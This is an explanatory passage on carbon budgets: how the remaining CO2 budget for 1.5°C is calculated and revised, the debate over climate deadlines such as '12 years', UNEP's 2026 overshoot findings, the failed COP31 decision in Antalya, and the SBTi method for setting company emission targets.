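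If every tonne of CO2 adds to the warming, the temperature will keep rising until emissions reach net zero, when removals from the air match whatever emissions remain. Emitting more slowly only delays when the world reaches a given temperature. Rogelj and colleagues explain that the temperature would level off at net zero, and that a world that had emitted too much would have to take the excess back out of the air to cool down again.

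The term "carbon budget" dates from the 1980s (Lahn 2018), but it became central to climate policy only after the IPCC took up the 2009 findings. *Changing climate change* (Lahn 2020) traces how this happened by comparing IPCC reports and drawing on their drafts, review comments and interviews with scientists. The fourth assessment, in 2007, did not use the concept. It focused on the concentration at which to stabilise greenhouse gases and the cheapest path to get there. The fifth assessment, in 2013 and 2014, shifted the focus from the rate of emissions to the total amount that could be emitted before stopping altogether.

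Lahn argues that this change came from the ordinary work of scientists inside the IPCC rather than from activists outside it. Activists made use of the change afterwards. A fixed total strengthened campaigns to leave fossil fuels in the ground and sharpened the dispute over how to divide the budget among countries.

### The formula

If CO2 were the only pollutant that affected the temperature, and warming stopped as soon as emissions did, scientists could divide the remaining warming by TCRE and have their answer. Rogelj and colleagues set out a fuller version, which the IPCC had used in a simpler form in 2018:

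Remaining budget = (limit − warming to date − expected non-CO2 warming − warming after emissions stop) ÷ TCRE − Earth-system feedbacks

The values below are those that Forster and colleagues used in June 2026 for the 1.5°C limit.

| Term | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | The agreed limit on warming | 1.5°C |
| Warming to date | Human-caused warming, averaged over 2016–2025 | 1.24°C |
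| Non-CO2 warming | Further warming from everything except CO2 by the time CO2 emissions reach net zero | 0.10°C |
| Warming after emissions stop | Delayed warming from CO2 already emitted | Zero |
| TCRE | Warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 | 0.45°C |
| Earth-system feedbacks | Carbon released by warming itself, for example from thawing permafrost, where other terms do not cover it | 7 billion tonnes |

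Estimates of warming to date depend partly on whether researchers use the temperature of the air just above the sea or of the water itself. Rogelj and colleagues found that such choices can change the estimated warming by about 10 per cent and the budget by more than 400 billion tonnes. The Paris Agreement does not specify which measure to use, so they recommend using air temperature everywhere.

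The term for non-CO2 warming depends partly on policy. Methane and nitrous oxide warm the planet, while sulphur pollution cools it by forming particles that reflect sunlight. As countries clean up their air, they lose some of this cooling. Forster and colleagues assume that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane emissions by about half, nitrous oxide by a fifth and sulphur dioxide by four-fifths. Depending on how much governments cut these other pollutants, the CO2 budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is more than the whole budget for 1.5°C.

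Scientists know least about the last two corrections. The temperature might keep rising for a while after emissions stop, or it might fall slightly, and calculations usually assume it will do neither. Rogelj and colleagues rated the understanding of feedbacks "very low". In 2019 they subtracted about 100 billion tonnes from the budget for feedbacks, compared with 7 billion in the latest calculation.

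### From degrees to tonnes

Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, which leaves 0.13°C before 1.5°C. The crude calculation divides this by TCRE:

0.13 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 290 billion tonnes

At the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, that would last almost seven years. Yet Forster and colleagues put the budget from the start of 2026 at only 130 billion tonnes, or a little more than three years of emissions. They start from the average for 2016–2025 and subtract the expected non-CO2 warming before dividing:

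(1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10) ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 billion tonnes

This budget starts from the middle of that decade. The world emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025, and feedbacks reduce the budget by another 7 billion. Subtracting both leaves about 140 billion tonnes. The published figure is 130 billion, and the difference is presumably due to rounding.

The crude answer is too large because it assigns all of the remaining 0.13°C to CO2. Total human-caused warming has also risen by 0.13°C since the middle of the decade. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the 213 billion tonnes of CO2 emitted in that time account for about 0.10°C of the rise. Other pollutants therefore caused roughly 0.03°C of the 0.10°C expected from them, and the other 0.07°C is still to come. Subtracting that from the remaining 0.13°C leaves only about 0.06°C for CO2, less than half of what the crude calculation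 assumed.

The budget would run out early in 2029 at the 2025 rate of emissions, but on the present trend human-caused warming will reach 1.5°C in about 2030. Forster and colleagues did not expect the dates to match exactly, because other pollutants will continue to warm and cool the planet and some warming from past CO2 may be delayed.

### Budgets for other chances and other limits

The budget of 130 billion tonnes gives only an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, so a government that wants better odds has to accept a smaller one.

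| Chance of staying below the limit | 1.5°C | 1.7°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 340 | 930 | 1,800 |
| 33% | 210 | 650 | 1,310 |
| 50% | 130 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 390 | 860 |
| 83% | 30 | 300 | 690 |
| 90% | 10 | 250 | 600 |

(Billion tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2026, from Forster and colleagues.)

These differences come from uncertainty about TCRE. If it is 0.53°C instead of 0.45°C, the 0.16°C available for CO2 since the middle of the last decade allows 300 billion tonnes instead of 360 billion. Subtracting the same 220 billion for past emissions and feedbacks leaves 80 billion tonnes. A modest change in TCRE removes more than a third of the remaining budget because those 220 billion tonnes make up most of the total. The same uncertainty matters less for 2°C, where the budget for an even chance would last 25 years at the 2025 rate. IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change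 2026* (2026), a briefing for policymakers by the same research group, gives the equivalent figure for 1.7°C as about 12 years.

The odds in the table are somewhat optimistic because they account only for uncertainty about TCRE. When Forster and colleagues also included uncertainty about delayed warming, other pollutants and feedbacks, some of the budgets for a high chance of staying below the lowest limits became negative. A negative budget means people have already emitted too much CO2 and would have to remove some to return to the limit. Even with only TCRE uncertainty included, the world has emitted the 30 billion tonnes that gave an 83 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* projected that this would happen during 2026.

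### How the estimates have moved

A carbon budget should shrink each year by the amount of CO2 that people emit, but published estimates have also changed because scientists revise the terms of the formula.

The most disputed revision came in September 2017, when Richard Millar and colleagues estimated that between 730 and 880 billion tonnes remained for 1.5°C from 2016, depending on the emission path. The IPCC's fifth assessment had implied about 250 billion tonnes, according to the Norwegian research centre CICERO. Millar and colleagues started from the warming that had already happened. The earlier budgets came from climate models run from the 19th century, and by the 2010s these models were somewhat warmer than the real world for the same total emissions. A discrepancy of 0.2°C or 0.3°C makes little difference to a budget for 3°C, but it can double or triple a small budget like the one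 for 1.5°C.

Millar and his co-authors (2017) wrote *Authors respond to misinterpretations of their 1.5C carbon budget paper* after what they called "a bit of a media storm". Climate Analytics (2018) objected that the new estimate of warming to date lacked a solid foundation.

The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C came out between the two. Its budget for about a two-in-three chance of staying within that limit was 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2018, after a deduction for feedbacks. That was still more than the fifth assessment had implied, even though the world had kept emitting about 40 billion tonnes a year in the meantime. For an even chance, the budget was 480 billion tonnes, or 580 billion before the deduction.

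Since then it has been possible to distinguish, at least roughly, between the emissions and the revisions. The figures below are for 1.5°C, in billion tonnes, and each budget counts from the start of the year in brackets.

| Earlier estimate | Later estimate | CO2 emitted in between | Effect of revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC 2018 report: 480 (2018) | IPCC sixth assessment: about 500 (2020) | About 80 | About +100 |
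| IPCC sixth assessment: about 500 (2020) | Forster and colleagues: 130 (2026) | About 250 | About −120 |
| Forster and colleagues: 130 (2025) | Forster and colleagues: 130 (2026) | About 42 | About +40 |
| Global Carbon Project: 170 (2026) | Global Carbon Project: 150 (2027) | About 43 | About +20 |

The first row depends on which of the IPCC's 2018 figures one uses. The report gave 580 billion tonnes before feedbacks, and the fall from there to 500 almost exactly matches what the world had emitted. But the sixth assessment included feedbacks, so the 2018 figure that also includes them, 480, is the fairer comparison. On that basis, changes other than emissions added about 100 billion tonnes.

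Emissions account for about two-thirds of the fall in the remaining carbon budget since the sixth assessment. Forster and colleagues attribute most of the rest to better models of aerosols, the particles that sulphur and other pollution put into the air. In these models, cleaner air exposes more warming than scientists had expected, which reduced the budget by about 100 billion tonnes. A newer set of scenarios reduced it by another 10 billion, and unexpectedly high temperatures in recent years reduced it by a few tens of billions.

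The estimate did not change between 2025 and 2026. The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes, but according to Climate Change Tracker, human-caused warming had risen less than expected, which largely made up for the emissions.

The newest figure comes from the Global Carbon Project, an international research group that tracks emissions. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, published in November 2026, put the budget at 150 billion tonnes, which would last less than four years at the present rate. The Japanese newspaper *Shimbun Akahata* (2026) reports that this budget counts from the start of 2027. It is larger than the 130 billion tonnes that Forster and colleagues counted from a year earlier, but the Global Carbon Project's estimate for that earlier date was already higher, at 170 billion tonnes. The difference equals about a year of emissions. For 2°C, the two groups' estimates were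 only 5 billion tonnes apart.

Scientists even revise their estimates of past emissions. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that past fossil emissions now look about 0.3 billion tonnes a year higher than they did in 2025, largely because cement reabsorbs less CO2 than researchers had assumed.

### Whether a revisable budget encourages delay

The 2017 revision worried Oliver Geden, a critic of global temperature limits. According to the University of Hamburg's *CGG visiting researcher Dr. Oliver Geden publishes commentary in Nature Geoscience* (2018), he argued that scientists had told governments for decades that it was "five minutes to midnight" but that they could still succeed if they acted at once. Governments did too little, emissions did not fall, and then a larger budget allowed everyone to repeat the message. He wanted scientists to stop saying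 that governments could meet the 1.5°C target if they took certain steps, and to say instead that the target was not plausible unless governments took them.

Geden attributed this to scientists' fear that politicians would otherwise give up. In Quartz's *What is a carbon budget*, he said scientists kept "shifting and shaping their assumptions to keep their story alive". Quartz gives the example of technologies for removing CO2 from the air, which modellers began to include on a large scale as emissions rose and 2°C became harder to reach. A table in Carbon Brief's *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises* similarly pairs the period of cumulative budgets with the promise that removals would balance any remaining emissions.

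Glen Peters, a researcher at CICERO, objected to the budget itself. In Energi og Klima's *Beyond carbon budgets*, he examined 13 scenarios that modellers called "below 1.5°C". In all of them the temperature rose to between 1.6°C and 1.8°C before falling. An analyst could add up the CO2 emitted before the temperature first passed 1.5°C, before it peaked, or by 2100, after large removals. Counting to the peak gave the largest budget, and counting to 2100 usually gave a much smaller one for the same scenario. Peters concluded that the budget was useful for explaining the problem but too crude for making policy. Like Geden, he preferred a target of zero emissions, for which each country could set a date that reflected its wealth.

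Rogelj and colleagues agreed that the variety of estimates had caused confusion and dampened enthusiasm for budgets, but they thought this was avoidable. If researchers reported every term of the formula, readers could see whether two budgets differed because of new evidence or different definitions. Forster and colleagues now report their terms this way, so readers can tell how much of the fall in the budget since the sixth assessment was due to emissions. This addresses much of Peters's complaint about definitions but less of Geden's, because a government can use a well-explained extension of the budget as an excuse just as easily as a confusing one.

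Other scientists replied that the extension did not justify delaying emissions cuts. Rahmstorf still called budgets "a very useful concept" in *Is there really still a chance for staying below 1.5 °C global warming?* (2017). Climate Analytics said any talk of "more time" was "completely ill advised", because emissions had to peak as soon as possible and halve by 2030 in any case.

Later estimates give Geden some support. *Global carbon emissions on track to exhaust 1.5°C budget in three years* appeared in 2025, and a year later the budget was again estimated to last a little more than three years. But revisions can also shorten the time left, as the new aerosol estimates did. Geden also weakens his own case by saying that budgets had influenced only what policymakers said, not what they decided. If so, a larger budget can hardly have caused them to delay, though it may have made the delay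 easier to defend.

A number that changes every year is also a poor focal point, which was part of the problem with concentration targets. Governments have avoided this problem by never writing a global carbon budget into a treaty. The temperature limit and the goal of net-zero emissions stay fixed while scientists recalculate how many tonnes can still be emitted. Rogelj and colleagues noted that net-zero targets might guide policy better than the carbon budgets that provide their scientific basis.

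A net-zero date cannot fully replace the budget, however, because it doesn't limit how much the world emits before then. If emissions fell in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes a year at the start of 2026 to zero at the start of 2050, the total would be about 500 billion tonnes, which gives an even chance of staying below 1.7°C. If they stayed at 42 billion tonnes a year until the start of 2050 and then dropped to zero, the total would be about 1,000 billion tonnes, nearly the whole budget for 2°C.

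## Deadlines drawn from the budget, and what happens when they pass

A carbon budget is a quantity of CO2, but most people know it as a date. If emissions stay constant, dividing the budget by annual emissions gives the number of years until it runs out. If emissions instead fall in a straight line to zero, the budget lasts twice as long, because the average rate is half the starting rate. In 2018 the IPCC's budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C was 480 billion tonnes, and the world was emitting about 40 billion tonnes a year. At that rate the budget would have lasted 12 years, until 2030. With a straight-line decline starting immediately, it would have lasted 24 years, with emissions reaching zero in 2042.

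### The milestones for 2030 and 2050

The IPCC took its own dates from computer scenarios of how the world's energy and land use might change. In those that limited warming to 1.5°C, or exceeded it only briefly and by less than 0.1°C, CO2 emissions fell by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero around 2050.

These scenarios can reach net zero as late as 2050 and stay within the budget because they make the steepest cuts first. If the world emitted 40 billion tonnes a year in 2018 and 2019, cut this steadily to 21 billion by 2030 (about 45 per cent below the 2010 level), and then cut it steadily to zero in 2050, emissions over the three periods would total roughly 80 + 305 + 210 = 595 billion tonnes. That is close to the 580 billion that the IPCC allowed before deducting feedbacks. Without the cuts of the 2020s, the world would exceed the budget even if it reached net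 zero in 2050.

Governments mostly wrote the later of the two milestones into law. Britain asked its official climate advisers what the IPCC's report meant for its targets, and in June 2019 Parliament raised the legal target for 2050 from an 80 per cent cut to net zero. The British law is stricter than the global milestone in one way, in that it covers all greenhouse gases, not only CO2. The European Union made climate neutrality by 2050 binding in 2021. China has announced a date of 2060 and India one of 2070. Together, these dates would not bring the world to net zero by 2050. If some large countries reach net zero ten or twenty years after that, others must reach it earlier or remove more CO2 than they emit.

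### "12 years"

On the day the IPCC published its report, the *Guardian* ran the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the figure to the IPCC's estimate that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. That was 12 to 34 years away, and the headlines used the lower end. Many people instead connected the 12 years with the 45 per cent cut, because that was also due by 2030. Dividing the budget by annual emissions happened to give the same year.

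One of these calculations gave the earliest likely date for reaching an agreed limit, another gave a point on a path towards net zero, and the third gave the year in which the carbon budget for an even chance of staying below the limit would run out. None of them implied that a catastrophe would begin in 2030. Wagner and Samaras called the deadline "both entirely wrong, and oh so right" in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*

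The phrase spread quickly. Asayama and colleagues credit the headlines with setting off calls for radical action, including the proposed Green New Deal in the United States, the school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. They probably give the headlines too much credit, since Greta Thunberg began her school strike two months before the report came out.

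Concordia University in Montreal and the Mercator Research Institute in Berlin also had clocks on their websites that counted down the seconds until the budgets for 1.5°C and 2°C ran out. Such a clock slows down if emissions fall, stops if they reach net zero and runs backwards if people remove more CO2 than they emit. Asayama and colleagues understood the appeal, because everyone has experience of running out of time, while degrees and billions of tonnes convey little urgency to people outside the field.

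### The case against deadlines

They nevertheless thought that deadlines were dangerous, partly because people who face a tight deadline often try to extend it. They described two ways governments might do this, one of which was to change how the budget is counted. A budget for 1.5°C can cover emissions until the temperature first passes 1.5°C, or until the year it falls back to that level. Counting to the later year allows much higher emissions in the meantime and lets politicians avoid appearing to have failed.

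The other way was solar geoengineering, which reflects some sunlight away from the Earth, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. This could hold the temperature below a limit while CO2 continued to accumulate. *Engineering climate debt* (Asayama and Hulme, 2019), by two of the same researchers, compared the combination of late emission cuts, solar geoengineering and CO2 removal to subprime mortgage lending. The world would run up an "emissions debt" and a "temperature debt", which later generations could repay only by removing CO2 on a very large scale. If they could not, they would have to keep reflecting sunlight indefinitely.

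Asayama and colleagues had political objections too. A government might use the language of emergency to justify geoengineering or authoritarian measures that climate activists never wanted. A single deadline also tempts people to judge policies only by whether they meet it and to overlook their fairness. Most climate damage arrives gradually and intermittently, so 2030 could pass without a visible catastrophe, and people might then conclude that scientists had raised a false alarm. The message might also alarm only people who were already worried and put off everyone else.

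They wanted the IPCC to reject the 12-year deadline publicly and complained that it and most climate scientists had stayed silent. But some had spoken up. In 2019 Myles Allen, who had led one of the 2009 studies behind the carbon budget, published an article advising protesters to be wary of the phrase.

### Experiments on deadline messages

Researchers can test the claim that deadlines put people off. In an experiment described in the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*, Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse randomly divided more than 1,000 people into three groups. One group read a news article that gave a deadline for meaningful action, another read an article that mentioned the deadline but refuted it, and the third read nothing.

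People who read the deadline article rated the threat of climate change as more severe than those who read nothing, and were more in favour of making it a government priority. They also felt more able to do something about it, individually and together, whereas critics had predicted despair. People who read the refutation felt more capable too, perhaps because they learned that action helps at any time, but their support for political action was not significantly higher.

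The comparison with people who read nothing is a weakness, since any alarming climate article might have had some of the same effect. A larger survey of 9,911 eligible voters in Germany and the United States, *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support* (Rinscheid and Fesenfeld, 2021), found less of an effect. Those who considered climate change urgent were more likely to support cheap policies, but no more likely to support ones that would visibly change how they lived. Presenting the problem in a different time frame did not raise support, or even feelings of dread.

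Countdowns seem to attract attention. Özlem Tetik and David Faro compared warnings that gave a date with warnings that gave the time left. London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* describes a test with about 20,000 readers of an online news site. Half saw a headline about drought by 2030, and half saw one about drought within seven years. The headline with "seven years" got 25 per cent more engagement. In another of their studies, people were more likely to donate to protect an endangered species when they learned how much time it had left. Yet 93 per cent of the media headlines that Tetik and Faro examined gave a date.

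Getting people to click on a headline is much easier than getting them to make an effort. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a study of 59,440 people in 63 countries, tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 per cent. None of the 11 led people to do more of a tedious task that would get trees planted, and several led them to do less.

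Together, these studies offer little evidence that deadlines cause despair, and not much more that they win support for costly policies. They also don't test the cry-wolf problem, because all their deadlines were still in the future. In *EU-wide survey to investigate the impact of lacking international cooperation*, Pahle, Schwarz and colleagues planned a study in 2023 that comes closer. They would tell some of 48,000 European households that emissions had reached a record and that national pledges amounted to about a third of what the Paris goals required, then ask households how much effort their own governments should make. One of the researchers' concerns was that populist parties might use the failure to argue that climate policy was pointless.

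### The deadline comes due

Some deadlines had already passed by then. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy published an essay in *Nature* called "Three years to safeguard our climate". It warned that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions rose or even stayed level after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) discussed the essay when the three years were up. Emissions did keep rising, and governments kept the goals but did not meet them.

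The first calendar year above 1.5°C was 2024. That one year did not breach the limit, but it made the coming breach harder to ignore. *Limiting Overshoot*, a report the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published in September 2026, concluded that the world would pass 1.5°C within a few years. According to Eos, an Earth science magazine, this was the first time UNEP had called staying below the limit impossible rather than unlikely.

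The report identified one path that would stay within the remaining budget. According to the news site Health Policy Watch, global CO2 emissions would have to fall steadily from 2025 and reach zero by 2031. This deadline is calculated the same way as in 2018, but from a much smaller budget. Forster and colleagues had estimated that 130 billion tonnes remained at the start of 2025, or about three years of emissions at the current rate. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, the budget lasts twice as long, about six years.

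UNEP gave the details a month later in its annual Emissions Gap Report, *The Point of Return*. UNEP concluded that exceeding 1.5°C was "imminent and unavoidable" after decades of insufficient action, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). With the smallest overshoot still possible, warming would peak at about 1.7°C to 1.8°C in the middle of the century, and even this would require far deeper emissions cuts than governments have pledged. The figures below are cuts in greenhouse gas emissions from 2025 levels, taken from UNEP's summary as reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

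| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the lowest overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% | 45% | 69% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% | 37% |
| National pledges, if countries carry them out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% | – |

"Unavoidable" here is partly a judgement about what people can achieve. No law of physics prevents emissions from reaching zero by 2031. Joeri Rogelj, one of UNEP's authors, explained in a social media thread (Rogelj 2026) that the modellers had ruled out some paths as unrealistic or harmful. They required wind, solar, hydroelectric and nuclear power and underground CO2 storage to grow in the near term in line with current trends and planned projects. They also limited the use of energy crops, to protect food supplies and wildlife.

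UNEP measures the gap between the emissions that pledges would lead to in 2035 and the emissions in a 1.5°C scenario. This gap would have been 25 billion tonnes with the previous year's scenario, but it is 16 billion with the new one. It shrank because the modellers replaced a scenario that was no longer possible with one that allows higher emissions and more warming, which, as Rogelj pointed out, is not progress.

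The other number is the date for net zero. In the new scenario, global CO2 emissions still reach net zero around 2050, as they did in the IPCC's 2018 scenarios, but warming peaks at 1.7°C or 1.8°C instead of about 1.5°C because the world has emitted several hundred billion tonnes since 2018 without beginning the decline. A government with a 2050 law might overlook this change because its deadline is the same. Even the higher peak would require greenhouse gas emissions to fall by 5.7 per cent a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with 5.0 per cent a year in the earlier benchmark, which assumed cuts starting in 2019. The new scenario assumes stringent action from 2025, which had already passed when UNEP published it. Every five years of emissions at the current rate adds about 0.1°C to the peak.

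### From a ceiling to a level to return to

Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, said 1.5°C was still the goal but the world would now have to approach it "from above". The target has therefore become a level to return to instead of a ceiling. In the new course, which UNEP called "overshoot, peak, and decline", the temperature passes 1.5°C, stops rising around the time CO2 emissions reach net zero, and falls back to 1.5°C by 2100.

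The Paris Agreement allows this reading without clearly requiring it. Rogelj had earlier resisted it. In Imperial College London's *Shifting the focus of climate-change strategies may benefit younger generations*, he and his colleagues criticised strategies that aimed for a temperature in 2100. They argued that the Paris goal applied at all times, and that such strategies tolerated dangerous warming in the coming decades and left later generations to undo it. He may not have changed his mind about what the treaty means, since a scenario that stays below 1.5°C throughout is no longer available to recommend.

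This closely matches the extension that Asayama and colleagues predicted in 2019, in which the budget runs until the temperature returns to 1.5°C, not just until it first reaches that level. They expected governments to use the extension to hide a failure, but UNEP announced the failure openly. UNEP also now calls for steeper annual cuts than before, so it has not used the extra time to ask less of governments. Nobody who promises a temperature for 2100 will be in office to answer for it, however, so governments could still use the extension to hide a failure.

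Some evidence also supports their worry about solar geoengineering. SRM360, a website that covers the subject, reports that academics, civil society groups, philanthropists and private companies are growing more interested in it as the climate goals slip out of reach.

### What the return would take

Net zero would only halt the warming. To lower the temperature, people would have to remove more CO2 from the air each year than they emit. UNEP estimates that the lowest overshoot would require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes over the century, more than seven years of current emissions, and storing all of it permanently. If most of the removal took place between 2050 and 2100, it would average over 6 billion tonnes a year, about 15 per cent of current annual emissions. UNEP considers it uncertain whether this is possible, for technical and social reasons.

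At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, removing 320 billion tonnes would cool the world by only about 0.14°C, which is less than the drop needed from 1.7°C or 1.8°C to 1.5°C. Different odds explain part of the gap. The scenario has a two-in-three chance of keeping the peak within 1.7°C to 1.8°C but only about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, and the peak at even odds would be lower. Cuts in methane, which disappears from the air within a few decades, probably account for some of the rest. The calculation leaves little margin, and some of the removals will only cancel out continuing emissions from farming and industry, without lowering the temperature.

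Staff at the research institute IIASA helped write *Limiting Overshoot*. According to the institute's summary of the report, removal can credibly bring warming back below 1.5°C only if the peak stays well below 2°C and countries have reduced their remaining emissions. Debra Roberts, another of the report's authors, said that governments' ambition would determine whether the overshoot lasted for decades or millennia, according to the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2026).

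A world that had returned to 1.5°C would differ from one that had never exceeded it. Hot days would become less frequent as the temperature fell. But an ice sheet that had begun to collapse would not regrow within any period that matters to governments, and the sea would not withdraw from land it had covered. Carbon from thawed permafrost would remain in the air unless people removed that as well. UNEP also lists coral reefs and ocean circulation among the systems at risk of irreversible change, and IIASA adds the Amazon rainforest.

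The length of the overshoot matters as well as its height. Ritchie and Wunderling noted that some systems can pass a natural threshold briefly without tipping, so a lower and shorter peak could spare an ice sheet that a longer one would destroy. Nobody knows how short the overshoot would have to be. Low-lying island states, which campaigned for the 1.5°C target, have the most to lose, because a lower temperature in 2100 cannot bring back submerged islands.

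### The failed decision in Antalya

Governments had a chance to respond jointly at COP31, the annual UN climate conference, in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Turkey and Australia presided together and drafted a cover decision, the general political statement that such conferences often adopt. In a version dated 19 November, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), governments would have expressed "deep concern that global peak warming is projected to exceed 1.5°C" and recognised that some of the resulting damage would be irreversible.

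The same draft reaffirmed the resolve to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C and added an aim "to limit both the magnitude and duration of any temperature overshoot". It proposed a high-level meeting on the science of overshoot and its implications for fairness between countries. But the paragraphs on overshoot gave no maximum acceptable temperature and no date for returning to 1.5°C, so nobody could have checked whether governments had met the aim.

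The draft also dealt with responsibility, recalling that rich countries had not made the 25 to 40 per cent cuts by 2020 that the IPCC had once indicated. It noted that past emissions had used up "at least four fifths" of the carbon budget for an even chance of 1.5°C. That fraction was about right at the start of 2020, when the world had emitted some 2,400 billion tonnes and had about 500 billion left. By the start of 2026 the world had emitted another 250 billion tonnes, and Forster and colleagues put the remaining budget at 130 billion, the same as a year earlier. On those figures, about 95 per cent of the budget had been used.

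The conference did not adopt a cover decision. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the presidency's final proposal, the "Antalya pact", in the last hours of the longest such conference ever held. The pact contained no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Many developing countries were also unhappy about the lack of progress on finance, including on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation. Carbon Brief reports that the dispute was over what governments would do and who would pay, not whether to keep 1.5°C. The proposed language on overshoot was still lost, because it was part of the rejected pact.

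### Keeping the number, replacing it or adding others

UN officials describe the situation differently. When *The Point of Return* came out, the UN's information office for Western Europe (UNRIC) called the 1.5°C goal "no longer viable" in the headline of its article, *Climate* (2026). Andersen had insisted the month before that 1.5°C was still the goal, and that there were "no good outcomes if we remain above 1.5C".

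Those who want to keep the 1.5°C target argue that 1.5°C of warming is still much less harmful than 2°C, and that exceeding a limit does not make it acceptable to do so. The target also has legal uses. The Center for International Environmental Law (CIEL 2026) rejected "managing" an overshoot and argued that governments have a legal duty to phase out fossil fuels instead of gambling on CO2 removal. Schelling's account of bargaining offers another argument for the target. There is no conspicuous stopping place between 1.5°C and 2°C, so governments that accepted 1.6°C could expect pressure to accept 1.7°C.

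But if governments keep 1.5°C as a level to return to, they still need to know how high the temperature may go first. The peak of 1.7°C to 1.8°C in UNEP's scenario is a model output, and no government has agreed to it as a limit. The only agreed limit on the peak is the Paris Agreement's "well below 2°C", which the treaty does not define. Governments could therefore treat this phrase as the real target without amending the treaty.

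An essay published by Resilience, an environmental website, warns against quietly replacing the 1.5°C target with "well below 2 degrees". It predicts that some people will claim 1.5°C was always impossible and carry on with the same tactics. The essay calls on scientists and campaigners to admit the failure and ask whether they misled the public by fighting for 1.5°C after it had stopped being plausible. *Overshoot should mark the end of the road for supposed 'policy relevance'* (Dyke, 2026) makes a related complaint about *Limiting Overshoot*. It describes much of that work as excellent but objects that it does not explain how the world got into this position, including the part banks played.

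Other critics want more attention to energy. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) faulted UNEP for saying little about phasing out fossil fuels. In Antalya, governments that could not agree on a common text made separate commitments in smaller groups. Around 80 countries adopted a goal of getting 35 per cent of consumers' energy from electricity by 2035, and growing coalitions promoted "roadmaps" for moving away from fossil fuels.

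Goals like these avoid the main fault that Victor and Kennel found in temperature targets, because a government can influence how many cars and boilers run on electricity far more directly than it can influence the global climate. It can also find out within a few years whether it is succeeding. But a country could meet the 35 per cent goal by burning coal for power. An electricity goal limits warming only in combination with other goals, and somebody has to calculate how strict they all must be. UNEP has begun to do this by publishing benchmarks for renewable energy and fossil fuels that match its lowest-overshoot scenario, so these benchmarks still depend on a temperature.

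In 2009, Tuvalu's envoy halted the Copenhagen talks over the 1.5°C target. On 20 November 2026, near the end of the conference in Antalya, Tuvalu's government announced that it would work with IIASA on a national roadmap for giving up fossil fuels.

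## Company targets derived from the global goal

Much of the world's CO2 comes from furnaces, vehicles and power stations that companies own, but a global temperature limit doesn't specify how much each company should cut. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) offers a way to work this out. According to Business Chief's *SBTi Launches New Corporate Net Zero Standard*, four organisations founded it in 2015: CDP, which collects environmental data from companies, the United Nations Global Compact, the World Resources Institute and the conservation group WWF. It is now a British charity that writes standards for company targets, and a subsidiary checks targets against them.

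By the end of 2025, SBTi had validated the targets of 9,764 companies, 40 per cent more than a year earlier (SBTi 2026). Of these, 4,299 were larger companies outside finance, and most of the rest were small or medium-sized. The total passed 11,000 by June 2026. Coverage is uneven. In France's CAC 40 share index, 70 per cent of companies had targets, compared with 39 per cent in the American S&P 500 and 4 per cent in China's CSI 300.

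A company that wants a target first counts its emissions in three "scopes". Scope 1 is what comes out of its own chimneys and exhaust pipes, scope 2 comes from generating the electricity and heat it buys, and scope 3 comes from its suppliers and customers. It then picks a base year and one of the permitted methods, calculates a target for five to ten years ahead, and submits it to validators, who check whether it follows the rules. The standard that SBTi (2026) published in June states that the validators don't verify the emissions data, but it requires large companies to have an outside auditor check their base-year figures.

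### Absolute contraction

In the simplest method, absolute contraction, each company cuts by the same percentage as the world. The usual minimum for 1.5°C is 4.2 per cent of base-year emissions a year, which the initiative took from the scenarios in the IPCC's 2018 report. A rough version of the sum is easy to do. The world was then emitting about 52 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, counted as the equivalent amount of CO2, and most of the scenarios that kept to 1.5°C had 25 to 30 billion tonnes in 2030. Taking the upper figure:

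(52 − 30) ÷ 52 ≈ 42 per cent over ten years, or 4.2 per cent a year

A company that emitted one million tonnes in 2020 would therefore cut 42,000 tonnes every year, reaching 790,000 tonnes in 2025 and 580,000 in 2030. Because the cut is a fixed number of tonnes, it becomes a larger share of the remaining emissions each year, rising to nearly 7 per cent of the previous year's emissions by the tenth year.

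Anyone can check such a target with simple arithmetic, and a board can see that the same number applies to its competitors. But the method does not account for differences in what companies can do. A software firm may be able to switch its electricity supply within a year or two, while a cement works has to deal with CO2 released from the limestone itself. The method also gives the largest allowances to the companies that emitted most in the base year.

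### Convergence within a sector

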